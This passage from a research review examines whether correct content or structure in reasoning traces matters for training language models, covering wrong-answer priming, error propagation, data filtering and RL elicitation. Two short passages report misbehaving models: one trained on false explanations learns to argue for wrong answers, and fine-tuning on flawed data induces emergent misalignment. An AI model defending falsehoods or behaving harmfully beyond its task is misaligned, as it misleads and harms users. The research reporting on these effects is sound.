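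A consistent format could also help by making the text before the answer more predictable. The main evidence is that accuracy recovered when every trace was swapped, but a shortage of examples in the mixed sets may explain that recovery. Consistency alone also doesn't explain the results on word problems, where fully swapped traces were perfectly consistent but did worse than no traces.

### From mazes to current reasoning models

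The experiments with swapped traces all kept the correct final answers and used narrow tasks and mostly very small models. The structure of the traces can matter even in path-finding, since *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that performance on a shortest-path problem depended critically on it.

Kambhampati and colleagues offer some evidence from larger models. They report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that accuracy fell when the company retrained it to write readable English. They also cite Dualformer, a model that learned to solve mazes from A* logs with steps removed. Neither example shows that irrelevant steps are enough, because a trace in two languages can still have meaning and an incomplete log still describes the right maze.

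Other results conflict on how much the text in a trace matters once a model has learned to reason. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30 to 60% of the steps had little causal effect on the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, and found that the text does influence the answer. A supporter of the prompt-addition view could accept both results, because added text can change an answer without being a derivation of it.

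OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck rejects the sceptical interpretation of current models. He told Quanta Magazine that the model behind a recent mathematical proof was "reasoning like a human would", and he dismissed an earlier sceptical study by Apple, attributing its results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Neither remark directly addresses the swapped traces. However, swapped traces did worse than no traces even on word problems of up to 15 operations, which gives some reason to doubt that irrelevant traces would work for long proofs.

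### Why unrelated steps harmed another model

Li, Cao and colleagues found that when they replaced most of the steps in the training traces with steps from other problems, their student model did worse than it had before training. Swapping whole traces did less harm in mazes, and several differences between the experiments could explain why.

Each entry in a swapped maze log still follows from the ones before it. The traces with inserted steps jumped between problems, which could have taught the student model to abandon a line of thought at random. That student also already solved about half of its test problems by writing steps that addressed the question. The new examples may have disrupted this habit, whereas the maze models had no habits to disrupt. The parts the researchers left unchanged cannot explain the harm, because the examples with inserted steps still ended in a complete, correct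 solution, while the maze examples ended only in a route.

Neither coherence nor pretraining alone explains the results. Swapped traces barely affected the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on familiar mazes. Cai and colleagues swapped whole traces between puzzles, which presumably left each trace coherent, but later RL worked very poorly.

The tasks also differ in whether the model needs the trace to find the answer. Qwen3-8B could solve almost all Wilson mazes without writing any working, so an irrelevant log did little harm. A competition problem usually takes a chain of calculations that a model cannot complete without writing them down, so writing about something else takes away its means of solving the problem. The same difference appears within the word problems, where swapped traces did little harm on short problems but left the model near guessing on long ones. Training the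 student model from Li, Cao and colleagues on whole swapped traces, with the correct solutions kept, would show how much of the harm came from the jumps between problems.

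## The case that correct content matters

Wrong examples can do harm that RL does not repair. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), RRV, Dineen and colleagues primed a model with solutions that used sensible methods but reached wrong answers. After RL, it did worse than the same model without priming. This is the best evidence against the claim that correct content hardly matters.

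### Sensible methods, wrong answers

The researchers wanted to teach a model several ways to approach the same problem. They took 64 pieces of advice, such as working backwards or first solving a similar problem, from *How to Solve It* by the mathematician George Pólya. A few concern tone more than method, and one is only to be determined and optimistic.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote its own training examples, using questions from GSM8K. For each question and approach, the model wrote 128 solutions from a prompt that described the approach and gave four worked examples. A program threw out the solutions with wrong answers. A second model scored how well each remaining solution followed the approach, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. This left 7,112 of the 7,473 questions.

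They trained copies of Llama on different numbers of solutions per question, then ran RL on a separate set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six competition mathematics tests.

| Correct solutions per question | pass@1 after RL (%) | pass@64 after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (RL alone) | 16.87 | 44.22 |
| 2 | 17.11 | 43.04 |
| 4 | 17.18 | 43.97 |
| 8 | 16.75 | 44.09 |
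| 16 | 18.35 | 48.09 |
| 32 | 17.32 | 45.21 |
| 64 | 17.91 | 47.62 |

More approaches helped, but not steadily, and two to eight did no better than RL alone at pass@64. RRV and colleagues suspect that 16 worked best because RL sampled 16 attempts per question, enough to include every approach. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and eight attempts per question, eight approaches did best on three of four tests. Variety also mattered when the number of examples stayed the same, as 16 solutions to each of 463 questions prepared Llama better than one solution to each of 7,408.

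For the wrong-answer version, the researchers asked for the same approaches but kept solutions with incorrect answers, using 2, 4, 8 or 16 per question. Accuracy after RL fell at every k as the number of approaches rose, and the models scored lower than with RL alone on all six tests. The results appear only in a chart, so the exact loss is unclear. The comparison is most informative at 16 approaches, where correct solutions raised pass@64 by almost four points and wrong ones lowered it. With fewer approaches, even correct solutions did not raise pass@64.

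A calculation in the same paper suggests why correctness might matter here. Suppose a model gives one continuation a probability of 1 − ε. If RL samples that continuation, a single update changes its probability by roughly

ηAε²

where η is the learning rate and A is the weight of the attempt. If the model instead divides its probability evenly among N continuations, the change is

ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N)

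With ε at 1%, the first expression gives 0.0001ηA. With 16 continuations, the second gives 0.059ηA, several hundred times more. RL can therefore more easily change a model that spreads its probability over several approaches. When an attempt fails, nearly all the probability it loses goes to the other likely approaches.

That is useful if the other approaches work, but if the model learned all of them from failed solutions, RL may only move it from one bad approach to another. The calculation does not depend on correctness, so this explanation still needs testing.

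The failures may also have been unusually bad. Llama found correct solutions to 95% of the GSM8K questions, so the wrong answers that were kept came from problems it could usually solve. A stronger model's failures on hard problems probably contain more sound reasoning.

### Why Countdown gave the opposite result

Gandhi and colleagues found that wrong Countdown solutions prepared Llama for RL as well as ordinary ones did. The two experiments used versions of the same model but differed in almost everything else.

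| | Countdown experiment | Pólya experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-3B, base | Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-trained |
| Behaviours before priming | Rare | Probably present |
| Writer of the traces | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The model itself |
| Problems in the traces | Countdown | GSM8K |
| Problems in RL | Countdown | A separate, harder set |
| Amount of priming | 1,000 examples, five passes | About 7,000 questions with 2 to 16 solutions each, one pass |
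| Measure | Accuracy on Countdown | pass@k on six competition tests |

The most plausible explanation is that one model lacked the behaviours and the other already had them. The base Llama rarely backtracked, so even flawed examples could help RL by making it backtrack more. RRV and colleagues think the approaches they studied were already common in pretraining text. If so, their model had little to gain from wrong examples, but could still learn from them to use the approaches badly. Testing this explanation would require using wrong Countdown solutions to prime a model that already has the behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues had such a model in Qwen, but they tried the wrong solutions only on Llama.

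Other experiments address some of the remaining differences. Instruction training and self-written traces are not enough to make wrong answers harmful, because Cai and colleagues' experiment had both and wrong attempts still did little harm on most puzzles. Using GSM8K is not enough either, because a model that Misra and colleagues primed with corrupted GSM8K solutions recovered almost completely.

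In all three experiments where wrong examples did little harm, RL used the same kind of problem as the examples. RRV and colleagues took their examples from grade-school problems and then ran RL on harder ones, so the model may have had little chance to unlearn its mistakes on grade-school problems. None of these studies varied whether the RL problems were the same kind as the examples.

The ability of the model that wrote the traces may matter too. After SFT alone, Chandra and colleagues got better results from a larger model's wrong-answer traces than from the student's own. The effect of the amount of training is harder to judge. If the wrong-answer sets were as large as the correct ones, Llama saw 14,000 to 114,000 examples in the Pólya experiment and 5,000 in the Countdown experiment, but the Pólya learning rate was a tenth as high. The choice of measure is an unlikely explanation, because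 the harm appeared at every k.

### Errors that spread

The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. In the correct Countdown solution, 30 − 25 = 5, then 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32. A local error might change the first result to 7 and leave the later steps unchanged. If the error spreads, the solution continues with 7 + 3 = 10 and 10 × 4 = 40.

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared local errors with spreading ones. They trained Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 traces from a program that did arithmetic one step at a time. They made local errors by changing digits after the program had finished, and spreading errors by changing values while it was running, so that later steps used the wrong numbers.

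Local errors did surprisingly little damage. With 70% of the digits changed in every trace, the model still learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly, though it failed at 90%. Errors did more harm when the task was finding the median of a list. At high noise levels, the model could often pick out the middle number, but it struggled with lists of even length, where it had to average two numbers.

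Errors that spread did much more damage. Performance collapsed on every task when each new value had more than a 50% chance of being wrong. On the median task, the model could not reliably learn to divide by two once that chance exceeded 30%.

Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can check several earlier steps before it predicts the next one. Most of those steps are still consistent with the right number after a local error, but when an error spreads, the later steps are consistent with the mistake instead.

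Their comparison exaggerates the difference, however, because the same percentage means different amounts of damage. Suppose each new value has a probability p of being changed. With local errors, any given value is correct with probability 1 − p. With spreading errors, a value at the end of a chain of m values is correct only if nothing in the chain has changed, which has a probability of

(1 − p)^m

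For p = 30% and m = 10, that is 3%, compared with 70% for local errors. Spreading errors also made some traces much longer. A fairer test would match the share of wrong values and trace length.

Havrilla and Iyer also prompted GPT-4 with damaged traces. Its accuracy at addition fell roughly in proportion to the share of damaged examples, whereas earlier studies had found that wrong reasoning in a prompt did little harm. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that GPT-4 had rarely seen this step-by-step procedure in pretraining, so it had to learn it from the examples. If so, correct examples matter most when the model has to learn something new from them.

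RL can repair damage from errors that spread. Misra and colleagues carried mistakes through the later steps of their examples because their model's own early mistakes usually spread that way. Their models still recovered after RL, so Havrilla and Iyer's advice to filter out spreading errors may matter most when SFT is the final stage of training.

### Examples that are always false

Errors can also be consistent across the whole training set. In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) had ChatGPT write true and false explanations for about 20,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice. For each false explanation, ChatGPT had to argue for a randomly chosen wrong option. Cho trained two 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different mixtures of true and false explanations. The table gives results for LLaMA 2.

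| False examples | Average over 16 tests (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| 0% | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| 25% | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| 50% | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| 75% | 51.1 | 49.3 |
| 100% | 45.7 | 19.7 |

Random guessing on MMLU would give about 25%. The model trained only on false examples scored lower, so it must have used some of its knowledge to avoid right answers. It also learned to defend wrong ones. Asked whom to visit when sick, it chose an engineer and praised engineers' problem-solving skills. Retraining on true examples restored most, but not all, of its performance.

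The sudden drop between 75% and 100% may occur because a training set that is entirely false gives the model a consistent rule to learn, which is that the right option is never the answer. On a question with four options, a training set that is 75% false presents each option as correct equally often. Its examples give no information about which option is right, so the model can fall back on what it learned earlier.

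Cho's experiment shows that models learn errors that share a pattern, but the scattered errors in wrong-answer traces usually don't share one. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much benefit remains when the content is wrong, because even entirely true examples raised the average by less than one point.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports harm at much lower levels of incorrect data. OpenAI's GPT-4o performed far worse than before training when 10% of the fine-tuning data was wrong, and became "catastrophically unreliable" when less than half was correct. Subtle errors were especially damaging. The training also caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave harmfully in other situations. The original GPT-4o was already near-perfect on these tasks, so the experiment shows how easily errors can damage an existing ability,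 but not whether a weaker model could have learned something useful from the same data.

### Does filtering help in practice?

Many developers still remove wrong answers. *ReThinker* (2026) describes using a strong model to check final answers so that the student does not inherit faulty reasoning. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) introduced a large open mathematics dataset and describes removing solutions with wrong answers from the part of it that combines reasoning with code.

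Such filters have shown little benefit in direct tests. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build an open reasoning dataset. They typically trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on mathematics, programming and science. They tried many ways to check or filter answers, and none gave a significant improvement. An earlier version of their dataset had excluded wrong answers in mathematics and programming, but the final version, with 1.2 million examples, left answers unfiltered.

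In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) even got better results by training on wrong programs than on correct ones. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programs, and the researchers ran tests on each one. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three sets and evaluated it on two collections of programming problems.

| Training set | Examples | LiveCodeBench (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
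| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Programs that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Programs that failed every test | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

Ahmad and colleagues point out that the wrong programs tended to come from harder problems, so difficulty may explain their advantage. A program can also fail every test because it reads its input in the wrong format, even if the reasoning behind it is sound. On CodeContests, the difference between correct and wrong programs was negligible.

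In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), the effect of adding wrong traces to correct ones depended on problem difficulty. On balanced sets of examples, it made no significant difference. On easy problems the wrong traces seemed to act as noise, but on hard problems they helped. Filtering also changes the kind of trace that remains. In *Hint Tuning*, it reduced the standard deviation of trace length from about 36,000 tokens to 8,000.

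Quantity alone does not seem to explain why training on traces with wrong answers can help. When Hou and colleagues added more correct traces instead, their student model's general reasoning hardly changed. They also had two larger models grade 10,000 wrong-answer traces from each of their datasets, and most of the intermediate reasoning was correct.

These results show that filtering by final answer is often a poor way to choose training data, but they don't show that correctness is unimportant. A fair test would compare correct and wrong traces for the same problems. Chandra and colleagues did this where they could, and correct traces roughly doubled their student models' accuracy on Countdown. Developers could choose a correct trace for each problem that has one, and keep a wrong trace only where every attempt failed. This would remove many errors without losing the hardest problems.

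### Is a bad inference content or structure?

Supporters of the structure view can reply that the most harmful errors are structural. Li and colleagues describe structure as the reflection, checking and backtracking that make a trace "logically coherent". They attribute the harm from deleting and rearranging steps to lost logical consistency between steps. By that standard, an error that ruins the rest of a solution might count as structural damage.

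Havrilla and Iyer found that spreading errors, which carry into later steps, did more harm than local ones. If structure means consistency between steps, local errors should do more harm. A local error breaks a connection between steps because the next step uses a number that no longer appears, while a spreading error can leave the connections intact. A supporter of the structure view could answer that spreading errors also changed the length and course of the traces, but that would need a separate test.

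The definition also puts some errors in both categories. Li and colleagues count an incorrect mathematical derivation as content, but a false derivation also breaks the logic between steps. Similarly, Yu and colleagues class a wrong calculation as knowledge, but it can also break the "logical chaining" that they class as behaviour. If researchers decide whether an error is structural only after seeing how much harm it did, no result can count against the structure view. They could even blame broken structure for the collapse after Li and colleagues randomised every digit, by arguing that numbers connect the steps.

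The view becomes testable once its supporters define structure in advance. The narrowest definition covers only the kinds of step and their order. RRV and colleagues' wrong solutions count against this version, because they were supposed to follow the same approaches as the correct ones and still did harm. But a solution can follow an approach in name and still be incoherent. In one example, a model answers a question about rotating a coloured octagon by comparing it to a line of men and women, writing that however the line rotates, "the females will always be at the ends". This is recognisably an argument by analogy, but it makes no sense. We would need to know how many of the wrong solutions were like this before using the result against the structure view.

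A broader definition of structure includes the connections between steps. Randomising digits breaks many of these connections, yet Li and colleagues' student model kept nearly two thirds of its gain when 70% of the digits were randomised. One could broaden the definition again and require most steps in the training set to follow logically from earlier ones. Scattered errors might then do little harm because valid steps would still outnumber them. This definition fits more of the evidence, but it requires most of the reasoning to be valid, so accepting it means accepting much of the case for correct content.

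A better experiment would compare two training sets with the same number of wrong values, differing only in whether later steps use those values. If consistency between steps matters, errors that later steps ignore should do more harm. If only the number of wrong values matters, the two sets should give similar results. If Havrilla and Iyer are right that models rely on earlier steps to correct mistakes, errors that later steps use should do more harm.

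## Whether structure can teach a skill the model lacks

Flawed examples should help a model that lacks a skill if their structure alone can teach it, but not if examples only bring out skills a model already has. Testing this requires a model that lacks the skill, or at least shows it too rarely to matter.

Researchers therefore sample the model a fixed number of times, k, on each problem before training (often hundreds of times) and count a problem as out of reach if every attempt fails. A rise in pass@k after training, at the same large k, suggests that the model learned a new skill, while a rise in pass@1 alone suggests that training elicited a skill it already had.

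The test can err in both directions. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a rare skill can look absent. A model can also appear to have a skill when it is only guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Programming problems are less prone to this error, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of test cases by luck.

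### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach

Some of the best results with flawed examples came only after RL, so it matters whether RL could have supplied the missing skill. The best-known evidence against this comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

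In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

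On the test problems, accuracy on a single try (pass@1) nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by about 5 points, or 43 problems. Most of that loss came after step 150, when pass@1 had almost stopped rising.

A fall in pass@256 doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost a skill completely. Suppose RL raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 80% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%. The average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%, even though the model can still solve both problems. To check whether less varied answers explained the decline they found, Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the original model's. This helped slightly, but the original model stayed ahead.

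RL also added few problems to the set the model could solve. On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a range of about 50 programming problems, RL added one problem and lost four. To rule out guessing, the researchers read the solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that the original model rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

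*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly only after RL. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. The paper attributes most of the benefit of short RL runs to formatting, but finds a modest gain in reasoning from longer ones.

A more controlled experiment shows that the examples a model learns from before RL matter a lot. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, invented an arithmetic in which scrambled symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. Each problem gives a list of operations and either the starting number or the result, and asks for the other. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen model on solutions that work forwards through the operations, another on solutions that work backwards, and a third on a mixture.

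All three copies solved about 80% of short problems after SFT. After RL on longer problems, the forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95% because it learned which method suited which problem. RL made the models more reliable at the methods they already used but didn't produce any new ones. This supports the idea that SFT must demonstrate a way of reasoning before RL can use it. But all the examples were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether solutions with wrong sums would have been enough.

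### Evidence that training can add a skill

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k is a flawed measure because it credits a model for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a second model judges the reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL stayed ahead of the original on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. The judge had only 8 billion parameters, so it may have missed errors or favoured a tidier style.

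One solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct shows how hard such judgements are. The problem is to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then treats 437 plus 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so the model still reaches the right answer, 73. A strict judge would reject the solution because of the arithmetic, but someone judging the method might accept it because the final equation is sound.

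Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning and β the chance after faulty reasoning. In a large group of attempts, GRPO gives those with correct reasoning an average weight of

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. RL can therefore improve the reasoning even though it rewards only answers. But if p is zero, there is no correct reasoning to strengthen, so the argument doesn't show that RL can create a skill from nothing.

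Sun, Cao and colleagues provide a more direct counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). They turned a 2010 computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles with a newly invented language. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its coloured tape contains a given sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary RL failed because no attempt earned a reward.

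The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This alone almost never produced a complete solution, but it moved the model close enough for ordinary RL to work. After they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. It is hard to describe this as RL making existing successes more frequent, since the language was new and the model had failed so often before. Someone who thinks RL only draws out existing abilities could still say that the model already had the component skills and learned to combine them.

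*Composition-RL* (2026) offers some support for the idea that models can learn a skill by practicing on combined problems. It reports training models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On three-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. The models trained on ordinary problems could already solve many three-part problems, so the results are stronger evidence that the training extended an existing skill than that it taught a wholly new one.

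A few worked solutions can also give RL a starting point. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each model up to 256 times per problem to find problems at the edge of its ability. They chose ten that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it failed to solve, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to all twenty. They then ran RL, and repeated the whole process three times. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

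So few solutions can hardly have taught the models much general mathematics, so this is a promising setting for testing structure. The teacher's traces included checks and alternative approaches, but they also contained mathematical steps that the models might have been missing. Training on the teacher's failed attempts at the same problems instead would show whether the structure or the steps mattered. If pass@256 still rose, that would be much better evidence for the structure view than another rise in pass@1.

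### What a student could already do in several tries

SFT on another model's traces can teach a student to solve new problems more easily than RL can, because the student doesn't have to find a solution itself. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek trained on traces from its R1 model. The distilled version had a clearly higher pass@k at every k they tested, unlike the version trained with RL. They conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns. R1's traces also contained facts, techniques and correct calculations, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of structure.

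The comparison by Li and colleagues points more towards elicitation. They fine-tuned eight student models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families on 17,000 R1 traces with correct answers, and seven improved noticeably. They also sampled each student up to 128 times on a set of Olympiad problems before fine-tuning, and used a checker with the correct answers to select the best attempt. The resulting best-of-N score is the same as pass@N.

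With one try, the fine-tuned students did about as well as their untrained versions did with 2 to 16 tries. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight tries, and fine-tuning helped it only slightly. Students that could already solve many of the problems in a few tries generally gained the most, as one would expect if training made an existing ability more reliable.

But this is only a correlation across eight models. A student that knows more mathematics may do better in repeated attempts and also learn new methods from R1 more easily. Llama may instead have gained little because R1's style was unfamiliar to it or because it needed more training. Llama also did much better in a larger experiment with GPT-OSS as its teacher, so it could learn more than it did here.

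Equal scores also don't mean the student solved the same problems. It might learn to solve ten new problems and lose ten that it could previously solve in several tries, and its score would still equal the old best-of-N score. Comparing the two lists of solved problems would show this.

The closest evidence on students trained on wrong-answer traces comes from Yu and colleagues, whose Qwen3-1.7B-Base student improved much more with one try per problem than with 16. That suggests the student became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but 16 tries are too few to rule out new skills. A stronger test would be to find problems that a student fails in hundreds of tries, train it on flawed traces for other problems, and measure how many of the original problems it can now solve.

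### Training on rules before language

Another approach is to train a model from random parameters, so there is no existing skill for the training to bring out. The maze models that learned from swapped search logs started this way, but their training data also included the correct route for every maze.

Other researchers first train a model on data that have rules but no facts about the world, then on ordinary text or code. If the model learns this second set faster than a model that skipped the first stage, it must have learned something general from the rules. Wu and colleagues used artificial tasks of this kind in their 2021 method, LIME. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu and colleagues used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, and found that these gave more benefit per token than natural language.

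Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tested a wider range of rules. Their programs generated short sequences, at most 128 tokens long, for tasks such as these:

- copying, reversing or sorting a list
- removing duplicates, so that 7 3 7 9 3 becomes 7 3 9
- combining two lists without repeating anything
- tracking a stack, in which the last item added is the first removed
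- continuing a string of correctly nested brackets
- predicting the next row of a cellular automaton, where each cell changes according to its own value and those of its neighbours

The researchers trained small two-layer models first on one kind of sequence, then on a separate task such as arithmetic or recall. In the recall task, a model is given 30 pairs of symbols and must produce the partner of one of them. Models trained first on nested brackets reached 98% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10% for models that skipped the first stage. Nested brackets require a model to keep track of which bracket to close, which may explain why training on them improved recall.

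Jiang and colleagues ran two controls that help identify the cause of the benefit. When they shuffled the tokens within the training sequences, the benefit disappeared. The training data still contained the same symbols in the same proportions, so exposure to the symbols was not enough. When they shuffled the trained parameters within each layer, which kept the parameters' values but destroyed their arrangement, accuracy fell sharply. The first stage had therefore done more than give the parameters a more convenient scale.

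The gains carried over to larger models and ordinary data. The table shows how much of the original data a model needed after the first stage to reach the same loss.

| Later training data | Rule-based tokens added | Share of original data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Computer code with comments | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics problems | 10.4 million | 86% |

For web text, 2.1 million tokens of artificial data replaced nearly 300 million tokens of English. The effect persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In a test on short Python tasks, a 124-million-parameter model that skipped the first stage of training solved nothing in 80 attempts per problem, while the same model with that stage solved some. By the pass@k test, the rules had extended what the model could learn from later training on code.

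### What carries over inside the network

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Jiang and colleagues kept one kind of layer from the first stage and reset the other to random values. The table gives results for the small models, including one assembled from parts of two others.

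| First stage and what was kept | Recall (%) | Addition (%) | Addition with digits reversed (%) | Sorting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first stage | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates, all layers | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Removing duplicates, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Cellular automaton, all layers | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention from removing duplicates, feed-forward layers from the automaton | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

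Learning to remove duplicates taught the attention layers something useful for recall, but the feed-forward layers nearly cancelled the benefit. The same training also made addition with reversed digits much worse. Each set of rules therefore teaches particular operations rather than one general skill that helps everywhere, and some of those operations interfere with later tasks.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) used a richer source of rules. Each training sequence shows a 12-by-12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states, changing over time. A small neural network with random, fixed parameters determines how the cells change. Every sequence comes from a different network, so a model must infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

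After training on 164 million tokens of these grids, models with up to 3 billion parameters learned ordinary text 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models without this stage. The grids helped more than the same amount of nested brackets or ten times as much English text. The gains in reasoning were smaller and less consistent. Pass@32 on GSM8K rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and pass@4 on a collection of varied reasoning tasks rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The gain in programming was not statistically significant.

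Resetting the attention layers removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. Lee and colleagues also looked for heads (components of attention layers) that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern, a step in copying what came next. Models trained on the grids had 22 times as many of these heads as models with random parameters. This shows that the models learned a reusable operation from the grids, but they might also have learned it from ordinary text.

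Jiang and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers were the most useful part to keep for natural language, but Lee and colleagues found that keeping them made learning from web text harder. The two groups used different rules and models, so what carries over may depend on how closely the artificial data match the later text.

### Unfamiliar content is not false content

These experiments show that a model can learn general operations from structure, without facts about the world or a pretrained skill to draw on. But the training data are correct by their own rules. A sorted list is in order, every closing bracket matches an earlier one, and each grid follows from the previous one. A reasoning trace with wrong sums breaks the rules of arithmetic, which are part of what the model is supposed to learn.

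The nearest equivalent to false content in these experiments is the shuffled sequence, whose output no longer follows from its input. Shuffled sequences gave no benefit, but shuffling also destroys the structure. Structure and content are hard to separate in a sorting task, because the order of the output is both the pattern the model must learn and the answer it must get right.

The two kinds of training also play different roles. Training on lists and brackets prepares a model to learn from billions of tokens of text or code, which still provide most of its knowledge. Training on wrong-answer traces usually comes at the end, when the model already knows much of the mathematics and can rely on it when an example is wrong. Learning to copy a symbol is also very different from learning when to abandon a failed proof.

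Havrilla and Iyer's experiments come closer to combining new procedures with false content. Their small model learned addition from heavily corrupted traces, but it had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Repeating the first stage of Jiang and colleagues' experiment with a growing share of wrongly sorted lists would show how much error a model can tolerate without earlier knowledge to correct for it.

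## What final-answer accuracy leaves out

Arguments for and against using flawed examples rely mostly on final-answer accuracy. Developers apply the same standard when they keep a training trace because its answer is right. But a trace with a right answer can still be bad training data, and a model that scores better can write less reliable steps or behave worse outside the task.

### Right answers reached backwards

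When a model cannot solve a training problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask it for the working. The Self-Taught Reasoner method (STaR), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets reasoning traces for difficult problems this way. These answer-conditioned traces pass the usual filter because their final answers are correct.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning traces written with the answer already given are good training material. Qwen3-8B wrote two sets of traces for the same mathematics problems. The prompt for one set contained only the problem, while the prompt for the other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept the 935 problems that had a trace with a correct answer in both sets. They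 then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on the correct traces from each set, using the same settings. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer (%) | Trained on answer-conditioned traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (university-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

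The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on its own ordinary traces barely changed its accuracy, while training on the answer-conditioned traces lowered it by about 16 points. Accuracy did not fall on the easiest problems, but it fell by about 20 points on the two hardest levels. The answer-conditioned traces were also shorter, but length did not cause the drop, because a model trained on ordinary traces cut to matching lengths, with their correct answers kept, scored 95.0%.

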